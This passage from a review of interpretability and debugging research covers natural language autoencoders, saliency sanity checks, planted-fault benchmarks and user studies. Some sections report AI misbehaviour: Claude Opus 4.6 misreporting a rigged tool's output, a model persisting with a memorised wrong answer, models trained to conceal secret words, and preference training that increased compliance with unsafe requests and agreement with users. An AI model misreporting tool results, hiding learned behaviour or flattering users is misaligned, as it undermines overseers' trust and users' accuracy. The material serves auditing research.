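where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.50 from $\bar{h}$, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

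Both models start as copies of the model under study, and training has two stages:

1. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.
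2. The verbaliser writes new descriptions and receives a higher reward the better the reconstructor rebuilds the activation. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from its original way of writing.

The first stage is necessary because an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense. Without this stage, some early runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE was rising.

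One advantage over an ordinary activation oracle is that nobody has to ask a question. Asking an oracle whether the user is Russian already suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could raise or lower an oracle's score by 10%. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites an earlier admission that one oracle "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low". *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also describes oracles' blind spots for particular concepts.

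The main practical drawback is that the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Investigators therefore need some other sign of trouble to choose which tokens to examine.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does next. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", and the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two reconstructions, $\Delta$, gave them a direction in which to push the model:

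$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", though the edit worked only about half the time. Researchers could test the Russian diagnosis the same way, by changing "Russian" to "English" in a description and seeing which language the model answers in. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report trying this.

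### How often the descriptions are false

The loss does not require a description to be true. If a verbaliser wrote "cats" whenever the text was about dogs and "dogs" whenever it was about cats, the reconstructor would learn the swap and rebuild the activations equally well, just as a model of house prices can fit data whose columns have been swapped. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general objection that a sentence may contain enough information to identify an activation and still explain it wrongly.

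Results from a similar method, which Slava Chalnev invented independently, support the same conclusion. Chalnev found that the method's descriptions could be used to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

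Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often descriptions are false by having another language model split them into separate claims and check each claim against the text Claude Opus 4.6 had been reading. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims that named a person or other entity, and 24% of claims about details. With a passage on Korean historical records, for example, a description might identify the subject correctly but name a source the passage never mentions.

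Claims that recur at several nearby tokens are also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference varies too much to settle whether a particular claim is true. The Russian descriptions are among the more trustworthy by these standards, because they concern a broad theme and recur throughout the transcript. However, the percentages cover only claims about the text, and nobody can check claims about the model's reasoning in the same way.

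*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also reports an experiment that closely resembles the cats-and-dogs example, using Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. One autoencoder was trained on sensible summaries and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. A language model then judged how many of the claims were plausible.

| Summaries used in the first stage | FVE after training | Plausible claims, before second stage | Plausible claims, after second stage |
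|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensible | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two reconstruct activations almost equally well, although the second one's descriptions are almost entirely wrong. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the text's last word correctly, and that word matters a great deal. An autoencoder that started with only the paragraph about the last word reached an FVE of 0.67. The experiment used a small model and little training data, and its sensible autoencoder was much less accurate than Anthropic's, so the percentages probably don't carry over to Claude. But Anthropic's autoencoder had a lower FVE of 0.61, which is further evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions.

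The second stage did remove some kinds of nonsense. When every summary ended with a sentence calling for Carthage to be destroyed, the autoencoder dropped it in fewer than 100 training steps. The sentence was always the same, so it took up space without helping reconstruction.

### Tests with a known answer

The most relevant test for the Russian case uses English essays by writers with nine different native languages. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to name each writer's native language, using 32 versions of the question. Qwen read either the essay or descriptions of its own activations at a few points in the essay. For almost every version, it was more accurate with the descriptions. Its activations therefore contained information about the writer's background that it didn't report when asked directly, and the Russian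 diagnosis assumes the same of Claude.

Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model than Qwen, was much more accurate just from reading the essays, so asking a capable model directly where the writer comes from might have been enough.

Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false statements by rewarding the verbaliser for true claims about the text and penalising it for false ones in a short final phase of training. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate, but when they did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Longer training did not always help either, because some information useful for auditing appeared early and then declined, even as the reconstructions improved.

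When researchers tried to predict whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour, several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, worked no better than reading the transcript alone. Descriptions of activations therefore don't replace tests such as the champagne swap.

This work is not independent of Anthropic, since Mossing works there and co-wrote the original paper, and Bazzani took part in the company's fellowship programme. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) at the University of Southern Denmark studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and had a natural language autoencoder describe the difference. This recovered the word for most of the models. The experiment, in which the answer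 was already known, supports the general idea that descriptions can reveal what further training taught a model.

Apparently nobody outside Anthropic has published a replication of the language-switching diagnosis. Outside researchers would need the early checkpoints and the training data, neither of which is public. But they could recreate the suspected fault by training an open model on a dataset whose prompts have been translated into English and whose replies remain in the original language. If the model then switched languages on new English prompts, and a copy trained on prompts and replies in the same language did not, this would show that such data can cause the failure. The experiment would also show whether the descriptions name the right language.

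### A false lead about deception

Another investigation of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how an explanation that looks accurate can point to the wrong cause. In Anthropic's automated tests, the model had sometimes misreported the output of its tools. In one test, it had to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 as the tool's result and did not mention the discrepancy.

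The investigators found sparse autoencoder features related to bugs and deception, so they considered whether the model was deliberately misleading the user. They then computed an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each feature contributed to later features and to the output. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 92, active on the tool's result, competed with one for numbers ending in 91, active on the original question. The model had calculated the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool, and this earlier result had the stronger influence on the output.

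The deception features were active, but only after the model had written 491. A language model generates tokens in order, so activity at a later token cannot have caused an earlier one. An activation oracle applied just after the answer produced similar claims, including that the assistant was trying to give "a subtly wrong answer". But 491 is the correct answer, and only the statement about what the tool returned was false. Anthropic concluded that the model represented its answer as misleading after writing it, but had not planned to deceive anyone.

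The two possible diagnoses call for different repairs. If the model were deceptive, its builders might train it to be more honest. If it relies too heavily on its own earlier calculation, they might train it on more examples in which a tool returns an unexpected result. The system card does not report testing either repair, so the explanation from the graph is also unconfirmed.

The May paper presents the evidence in a different order from the system card. In the paper, the descriptions first suggest that the model had calculated the answer in advance, and the attribution graph supports this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer the case as an example of using descriptions to form a hypothesis and a more resource-intensive method to check it. In the system card, the first hypothesis was deception, and the graph led the investigators to the better one. The case is therefore good evidence for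 checking a hypothesis with a second method, but weak evidence that the descriptions alone would have produced the right hypothesis.

### A wrong answer that training had rewarded

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a second behaviour that they traced to training data, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". During training, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out one answer to a problem and then repeatedly wrote another. In the system card's example, the model needs the area $S$ of a triangle and reaches the equation

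$$-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12$$

which gives $S = 24$. It says several times that the answer is 24, keeps writing 48, complains about doing so and finally submits 48.

The label for this problem was wrong, and training had rewarded the model more for answering 48. Anthropic says it often saw the behaviour on problems with incorrect labels. In the attribution graph, the answer came from a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the question. An activation oracle applied to a token in the question also described 48 as the standard answer. So the model had probably memorised the rewarded answer, which then competed with its calculation.

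This is stronger evidence than in the Russian case, because the investigators found a wrong label on the exact problem the model failed on. But the diagnosis still hasn't been confirmed by correcting the label and doing a new run. The system card also doesn't give the rate of the behaviour on problems with correct labels, which is needed to judge how much the wrong labels contributed. One test that would take little compute is to give the same problem to a checkpoint from before the model first trained on it.

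The descriptions deserve only part of the credit for tracing the behaviour to its origin. The paper introduces the case as one where they helped, but according to its appendix, the team already suspected memorised wrong labels before using the descriptions. Solving the problems again by another method and comparing the answers with the labels could find such errors without examining activations.

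### Predicting what a model will learn from its data

Anthropic's investigations worked back from a failure to the data, whereas *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) starts with the data and predicts what a model will learn from it. The paper studies preference data, in which each prompt has a chosen reply and a rejected one. Training makes the model favour replies like the chosen ones, but these may also differ from the rejected ones in ways that nobody meant to reward.

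Their method runs a sparse autoencoder on the prompts and replies and groups features that tend to be active together. For a group of reply features, let $u_i$ be the amount by which the chosen reply in example $i$ expresses them more strongly than the rejected one. For a set $S$ of prompts on a similar subject, the method calculates

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{i \in S}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{i \notin S}[u_i]$$

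Suppose $u_i$ measures the use of web links and averages 0.30 for prompts on sensitive subjects and 0.05 for all others. The difference of 0.25 suggests that training will teach the model to add links when the subject is sensitive. Subtracting the second average removes any preference for links common to the whole dataset.

Bhalla and colleagues tested their predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a public preference dataset, and comparing its replies before and after. They made two kinds of prediction. The first began with a group of reply features and looked for the parts of the dataset that favoured it. These predictions matched the actual changes closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.9. The second began with a group of prompts, as in the example above, and these predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.58. Many groups of prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change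 the model noticeably.

The method also pointed to faults in the model's behavior. After training, the model scored lower on a safety test and complied with some unsafe requests it had previously refused. It agreed more readily with users' speculative ideas about physics and added more links to replies on sensitive subjects.

The $R^2$ values may slightly overstate how well the method works, because the same sparse autoencoder supplied both the predictions and the measurements of change. Any kind of behaviour the autoencoder misses will also be missing from the comparison. The separate tests of safety and other behaviours don't have this weakness.

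Bhalla and colleagues then tried several repairs. One removes the tokens that express an unwanted habit from the training data. Another lowers the reward $r$ in proportion to a score $s$ for the habit:

$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

They applied these repairs to formatting habits that the model had picked up from Dolci, such as overusing bold type, tables and emoji. These two repairs were the most consistent at returning the habits to their earlier levels, and they generally preserved accuracy on other tasks. The formatting diagnosis was therefore followed by a repair and a new run, unlike the diagnoses in Anthropic's cases. However, excessive formatting was already a well-known problem that people could have suspected without a sparse autoencoder.

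In another experiment, Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits, including overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins, by altering 5% of the training examples. The repairs substantially reduced the traits, but removing tokens worked less well for broad traits such as overconfidence, which are not confined to a few words. Because the researchers knew what they had planted, the experiment tests the repairs and not the method's ability to find an unknown fault.

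The method would have needed changes to find the suspected fault in Claude's data, because it compares a chosen reply with a rejected one, and each mismatched example had only one reply for the model to imitate. Comparing those replies with the model's own replies to the same prompts might work, since the most obvious difference would be the language.

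## Planted faults: which explanation methods reveal them

The cases so far show that explanations can help people find faults, but not how often they do. A detection rate is the number of faults found divided by the number present, and published cases give only the number found. Someone who inspects a heat map, sees nothing odd and releases a faulty model has no discovery to publish, so seven published successes could have come from ten attempts or from seven hundred.

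Researchers avoid this problem by planting faults. They then know how many faults there are, and can run the same method on a sound model to measure how often it raises false alarms. A single planted fault, such as the swapped room codes, is not enough to estimate the detection rate, because one success in one attempt is compatible with any rate above about 5%.

### Four faults and fifteen methods

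In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues planted four faults in image classifiers and tested 15 feature attribution methods on them. Seven, including SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients, build on the gradient. Another two are LIME and SHAP. The other six change the rules for passing values backwards through the network. They include deconvolution, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at every rectifier.

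To compare two heat maps $A$ and $B$, they used structural similarity (SSIM), which Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, write for one patch as

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{C_1 + 2\mu_A\mu_B}{C_1 + \mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2}\cdot\frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_{AB}}{C_2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is a patch's average value, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{AB}$ the covariance of the two patches, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants. Identical maps score 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. Adebayo and colleagues also used rank correlation, which measures whether two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance.

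"Debugging Tests for Model Explanations" planted a spurious correlation by pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The classifier learned the shortcut. Given only the backgrounds, it still chose the matching class 97% of the time, so a good heat map should highlight the background. The paper scored each method's heat maps for similarity to a mask that gave the background full weight and the animal none. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. With a looser mask, all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98.

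The looser mask is weak evidence, because it weights the background by the heat map that the same method produces for that background without the animal. An edge detector, which doesn't use the model, would find nearly the same lines in the background with or without the animal, so it would score well too. For comparison, Adebayo and colleagues give the score for random noise (about 0.000003), but not for a model that had learned to recognise the animals.

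For mislabelled examples, they flipped 10% of the training labels. They then compared heat maps of the same training picture from a model trained with the correct label and a model trained with the wrong one. The maps were similar for every method, with similarity scores from 0.73 to 0.99, so they gave no clear sign of the error. But the model may not have learned many of the wrong labels, and a heat map can't reveal a wrong label that the model didn't learn. The model's accuracy on the training pictures was 93.2%. If that figure counts the flipped labels as correct, the model could have reached it by learning all the correct labels and only about a third of the wrong ones.

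Influence functions, a different kind of explanation, looked more promising. They estimate how much each training example affects the model's error on a given picture. Adebayo and colleagues ranked each training picture by its influence on the model's error on that same picture. They then had to check an average of 11% of the set to find a particular mislabelled one, whereas checking in random order would take 50% on average. They tried this on only 50 examples and warn that it needs much more testing.

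They imitated an accidental loss of weights by replacing the weights of VGG-16 with random ones, layer by layer from the top. The gradient maps changed, but those from guided backpropagation, deconvolution and several similar methods hardly did. A proof by Sixt and colleagues, which they cite, explains why. These methods multiply by matrices whose entries are mostly positive, and many such multiplications make different starting points look alike. Suppose two classes start as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and every layer applies the matrix

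$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

After four layers they are $(41, 40)$ and $(40, 41)$. The heat map is then almost the same for both classes, and changes in the top layers barely affect it.

The last fault was an input unlike the training data. Adebayo and colleagues took small pictures of clothing and compared heat maps from a model trained on clothing with maps from models trained on digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet. Many pairs looked alike. For the gradient method, the clothing and digit models' maps had a structural similarity of 0.70 but a rank correlation of 0.001. Rank correlation could therefore distinguish maps that a viewer might not, but using it requires a suitable model for comparison, which the user of a misapplied model may not have.

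The study also had 54 participants, over 80% of whom reported experience with machine learning. They acted as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw pictures, predictions and heat maps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model.

| Planted fault | Heat maps | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Most methods highlighted it | Unsure; median ratings of 2, 2 and 3 |
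| Wrong labels | Little change with any method | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
| Randomised weights | Gradient maps changed; guided backpropagation and similar methods hardly did | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Often looked alike, but ranked pixels differently | Rejected the model because of its predictions |

Participants saw a much more severe version of the wrong-label fault, with all the training labels randomised instead of 10% flipped. Only the spurious background tested the heat maps properly, because that model's predictions were usually right. With gradient maps, the average rating fell from 3.88 for the sound model to 2.35 for the faulty one, and with SmoothGrad it fell from 3.77 to 1.98. With Integrated Gradients, it rose slightly, from 2.81 to 3.05. The two falls may not be due to the maps alone, because participants also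 saw the pictures, in which every beagle stood in a canyon and every pug on a highway, and there was no group without heat maps.

### Tests on networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the randomised-weight test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that a map that stays the same when a network's weights are randomised cannot help debug those weights. They randomised the weights from the top layer down, and also one layer at a time. In a companion test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them, then compared these networks' maps with those of normally trained networks.

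Gradient saliency passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last filtering layer to make a coarse map. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed, and their maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge because the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs of the scores changed, so the rank correlation fell to zero almost at once. A viewer who ignores the signs could mistake a map from a randomised network for a valid explanation.

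One objection is that the result depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a random network's map and a correct map may both highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one task, each picture contained two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. The gradient did the same, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer either method.

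Their evidence is mainly example pictures, and they compared a trained network with a completely random one. A method can pass that test if its output depends on the lower layers but not the upper ones. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that guided backpropagation's output barely changes when the top layers of VGG-16 are randomized.

Binder and colleagues object to the score itself. If a "method" returns random noise, the covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ is about zero, and the second factor of the SSIM formula shrinks to

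$$\frac{C_2}{C_2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

With variances of 0.05 and $C_2 = 0.0009$, this is 0.009. Noise therefore looks extremely sensitive to the weights, and gradient maps may do well partly because they are noisy.

They also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure. Let $\phi$ be the lower layers, which the test leaves unchanged, and $g$ the upper layers, so the model computes $g(\phi(x))$. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it for any $g$, so the lake should stay dark on the map. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer, randomising one layer may also leave much of the output intact.

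When Binder and colleagues instead covered parts of pictures and measured how well the heat maps predicted the change in output, guided backpropagation and LRP clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients. Binder and four of his five co-authors also helped introduce LRP, so they are not neutral judges, but anyone can check the algebra behind their argument about noise. The randomised-weight test is still useful for the narrow purpose of finding out which layers affect a map. A method that ignores the top layers can't reveal a fault there, but it may show a shortcut that the lower layers have learned, as LRP did with the source tag on the horse pictures.

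Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on activations from language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and from versions of those models with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to predict which words would activate the feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, these predictions were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones.

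The features were not equally informative, though. In random networks they mostly responded to one word or a few, while in trained networks they became less tied to particular words in later layers. A feature with an accurate description may therefore reflect the input text rather than anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing against a random network.

### When nobody knows what to look for

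In the background test, the researchers also knew where to look, an advantage real investigators lack. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three signals in X-rays of hands and knees and in pictures of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each signal appeared in images of only one class, such as hands of children who had not reached puberty.

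To check that the models had learned the signals, they first added each signal to pictures that a model had assigned to other classes, and counted how many the model then assigned to the class that the signal accompanied. They called a model spurious if more than 85% of the pictures changed class and normal if fewer than 10% did. They then gave both kinds of model pictures with the tag. The table shows how similar the resulting heat maps were to an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

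| Method (spurious model / normal model) | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The spurious models' maps highlighted the tag, but so did the normal models' maps, often nearly as strongly. In the dog pictures, the gradient map matched the tag better when the model did not rely on the tag. These results suggest that a highlighted tag alone is poor evidence of a shortcut. The 2020 background test did not include this comparison with normal models. A normal model may still respond slightly to the tag, since the 10% limit counts only changes of class. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomised-weight test, separated the two kinds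 of model at least as well as the other methods overall.

The blurred background was much harder to detect. On the hand X-rays, similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.21, even though the researchers knew about the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' maps on ordinary pictures, to imitate an investigator who doesn't know about the signal and has no pictures containing it. High similarity would mean that the maps give no warning. For the tag on the hand X-rays, guided backpropagation scored 0.75, but the other methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity by the paper's own guide. These low scores fit poorly with the conclusion that the methods fail to give a warning, although a difference between maps isn't necessarily a warning. Two normal models' maps might differ just as much, and an investigator with one model has no second map to compare.

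The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures whether moving a model's activations towards a concept, defined by example pictures, raises the score for a class. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied those as concepts, and it raised no false alarms on normal models. It missed the blur. When they supplied only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the results for spurious and normal models were too similar to tell apart. An automated version that cuts pictures into segments and uses them as concepts isolated the tag in only 25% of examples. Influence functions worked if the investigator started from a picture containing the signal. In an accompanying study of 200 people, those who had no advance warning did not clearly reject the spurious models with any method.

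An investigator who doesn't know what the signal is may still come across pictures that contain it. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag, so a random sample of 20 would have a 99% chance of including at least one tagged picture. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) planted a rarer signal, a rule that affected less than 3.3% of film reviews, so 20 random reviews would have at most a 49% chance of including an example. They point out that many tests show people only examples with the fault, which makes explanations look more useful than they would be in practice. Grouping heat maps, as SpRAy does, might help with rare signals, but the 2022 study did not test this.

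### A mathematical limit

Some mistakes in reading feature attributions are unavoidable, whatever the quality of the software. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete, which means that their scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. Take two models with one input, a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 3x & \text{if } x \le 0.5 \\ 2 - x & \text{if } x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

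Both $f$ and $g$ output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value, so any complete method has to give the input a score of 1 in both. But increasing the input to 1.1 raises $f$ to 1.1 and lowers $g$ to 0.9. Someone who takes the positive score to mean that a larger input would raise the output is right about $f$ but wrong about $g$, and can't tell from the score which model they have.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2024), extends this argument to models with many inputs. It covers methods that are both complete and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of models equal the sum of each model's scores. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, such scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves near an input.

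The theorem shows what can happen across a class of models, not what happens in every trained network. There are still other ways to answer the question. The gradient, which is not complete, is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$. Changing the input and rerunning the model also gives the answer directly, as when Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a picture of a horse. Although the score of 1 doesn't answer this question, it correctly measures how much the output changed between the baseline and the actual value.

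### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

A detection rate for planted faults is useful only if they are about as hard to find as real ones. Randomised weights are a poor substitute for a silent failure because they make the predictions wrong. Idahl and colleagues note that monitoring the loss and ordinary performance scores is enough to catch such faults. They want planted faults that could occur naturally and that leave a model making correct predictions for the wrong reasons.

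An earlier experiment inserted the word "text" into positive film reviews and "video" into negative ones, which often produced ungrammatical sentences that a reader would notice. Idahl and colleagues instead deleted every negative review that contained the word "movie". The remaining reviews were genuine, but the model learned to treat "movie" as a sign of praise. On test reviews containing the word, its accuracy fell to 47.5%, about the same as guessing.

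For language models, the way researchers plant a behaviour can matter as much as the behaviour itself. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. Some of the seven training methods had the model imitate example conversations or learn from documents that implied the quirk, while others used preference data. The most realistic method worked the quirk into the preference data from the original model's training, instead of adding a separate stage afterwards.

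A strongly expressed quirk might be easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then gave the models prompts unrelated to the quirk and tried four explanation methods, including activation oracles. The success rates still varied widely. Quirks produced by the realistic method were usually among the hardest to find, and activation oracles identified them 10.8% of the time. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods depended on the quirk, the explanation method and the underlying model.

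Szablewski and colleagues also had new models learn the quirks from the replies of the 61 models. Activation oracles were right 16.3% of the time for these copies and 41.1% of the time for models trained directly, although the two groups showed the quirks about equally often. They suggest that the artificial style of the training data leaves a trace in the original models that the copies don't inherit. If so, an oracle may partly be detecting that style instead of the quirk.

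Mixing in unrelated training data, a common way to make a planted quirk more realistic, had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Changing the order of the training data also made little difference, so chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the gaps between training methods. However, this check covered only the cake models, which were already hard to interpret.

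The models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were harmless, so the percentages may not apply to larger models or to behaviour such as deception. But the results weaken any claim based on faults planted in only one way. They may also weaken the conclusions of the Danish experiment, which recovered secret words by comparing a trained model with its original. Szablewski and colleagues generally needed the same kind of comparison to get their best results, but investigators of a real fault often have no sound version of the model to compare it with.

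### Tools that monitor training

Software engineers have instead looked for faults in the statistics of the training run, such as the loss and the size of the gradients. At a 2025 software engineering conference, Jahan and colleagues presented a classifier that learns to recognise faulty training programs partly from such statistics. It then applies an explanation method to its own classification to suggest the cause. Because the method explains the fault detector's decision, nobody has to interpret a heat map of the faulty model.

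Results for these tools also depend on how closely the planted faults resemble real ones. The automated checks in torchtest2 caught most of the faults that Gwardys injected but few of the real bugs. TrainCheck, however, detected nearly all the real silent errors in its test, so monitoring can work well on real faults that break a rule correct programs follow.

Comparing these results with the heat-map scores would be misleading because the tests mostly involve different faults. A missing call to `zero_grad()` changes the gradients during training, so a program can detect it without knowing what the model is for. The classifier that learned to recognise sky and bamboo trained normally and scored 97% on test pictures with the same backgrounds. Its training statistics would give little reason for concern, but a heat map could lead someone to try a bird on a different background.

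## Whether people and automated investigators find the fault

A heat map can highlight a shortcut without convincing people that the model is faulty. In the 2020 debugging tests, most explanation methods highlighted the background that a dog classifier relied on, but participants remained unsure about the classifier. Finding a fault therefore depends partly on who examines the explanation. Researchers have tested whether people and, more recently, AI agents find such faults.

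### Data scientists and a table with known faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six data scientists about problems they met in their daily work and built those problems into a test. They altered the Adult Income data from the 1994 US census, which researchers use to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven data scientists each received the altered data, a trained model, an explanation tool and some questions. Six had the curves of an additive model, and five had SHAP values for a model made of decision trees. Both models were correct on about 90% of the test data.

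| Problem | Question | Found by |
|---|---|---:|
| Age replaced with the average, 38, for 10% of people earning over $50,000 | How does age relate to income? | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer split into "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." | How does type of employer relate to income? | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in two columns | How does each column relate to income? | 3 of 11 |
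| Weekly hours grouped into arbitrary bands, such as 30–60 | How do hours relate to income? | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 | Would the model work today, after adjusting for inflation? | 10 of 11 |
| Only 20 misclassified people to learn from | How could the model be more accurate? | 8 of 11 |

The best result is weak evidence about the tools, because people can doubt a model trained on data from 1994 without seeing a graph. The first four rows list faults that the researchers put into the data. Participants found these faults 11 times out of a possible 44 (25%), even though each question pointed to the affected column.

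The age fault is much like the filled-in lung measurements in the intensive care data, except that it produces a spike instead of a drop. Suppose a sample of 1,000 people includes 240 high earners, and also includes 25 people who are really 38, 8 of whom are high earners. If 24 other high earners are wrongly recorded as 38, the share of high earners at that age rises from 8 in 25 (32%) to 32 in 49 (65%). The curve then jumps at 38 and drops again at 39, which no real effect of age would explain. Seven of the eleven participants did not identify the problem.

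Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. They concluded that people trusted the tools too much, partly because the tools were publicly available and produced graphs. Few participants could accurately describe what the graphs showed, even with a tutorial. Participants leaned towards deploying a model even after noticing something suspicious about it, and even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less.

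The hands-on test doesn't show whether participants would have found fewer faults without an explanation tool, because all eleven had one. Participants did better with one tool than with the other, but groups of five and six are too small to establish which tool is better. Listing the most common values in each column might have exposed both the repeated age and the three names for federal employees.

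### When the formula is visible

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch a model's mistakes more easily when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predictions. Everyone who had a model saw the same predictions for the same apartments, so only the presentation differed.

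The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including 252 who had no model. Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the true price of each, and then estimated the prices of twelve more. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. To measure how well people corrected these mistakes, the researchers compared each person's own estimate with the model's prediction.

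People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict. However, people who saw the weights corrected the two bad predictions less than people who saw only the predictions. On ordinary apartments, where following the model would have made participants more accurate, they did not follow the two-input model with visible weights any more closely than the other versions.

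An invented formula shows why a visible calculation may not reveal a mistake:

$$\text{price} = 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} + 300{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms}$$

Under the formula, a 700-square-foot one-bedroom apartment is worth $1.0 million with one bathroom and $1.6 million with three. Checking the arithmetic won't reveal the fault, because the arithmetic is correct. The formula wrongly assumes that a third bathroom adds as much value to a one-bedroom apartment as to a larger one, and people have to think about apartments rather than the formula to notice this.

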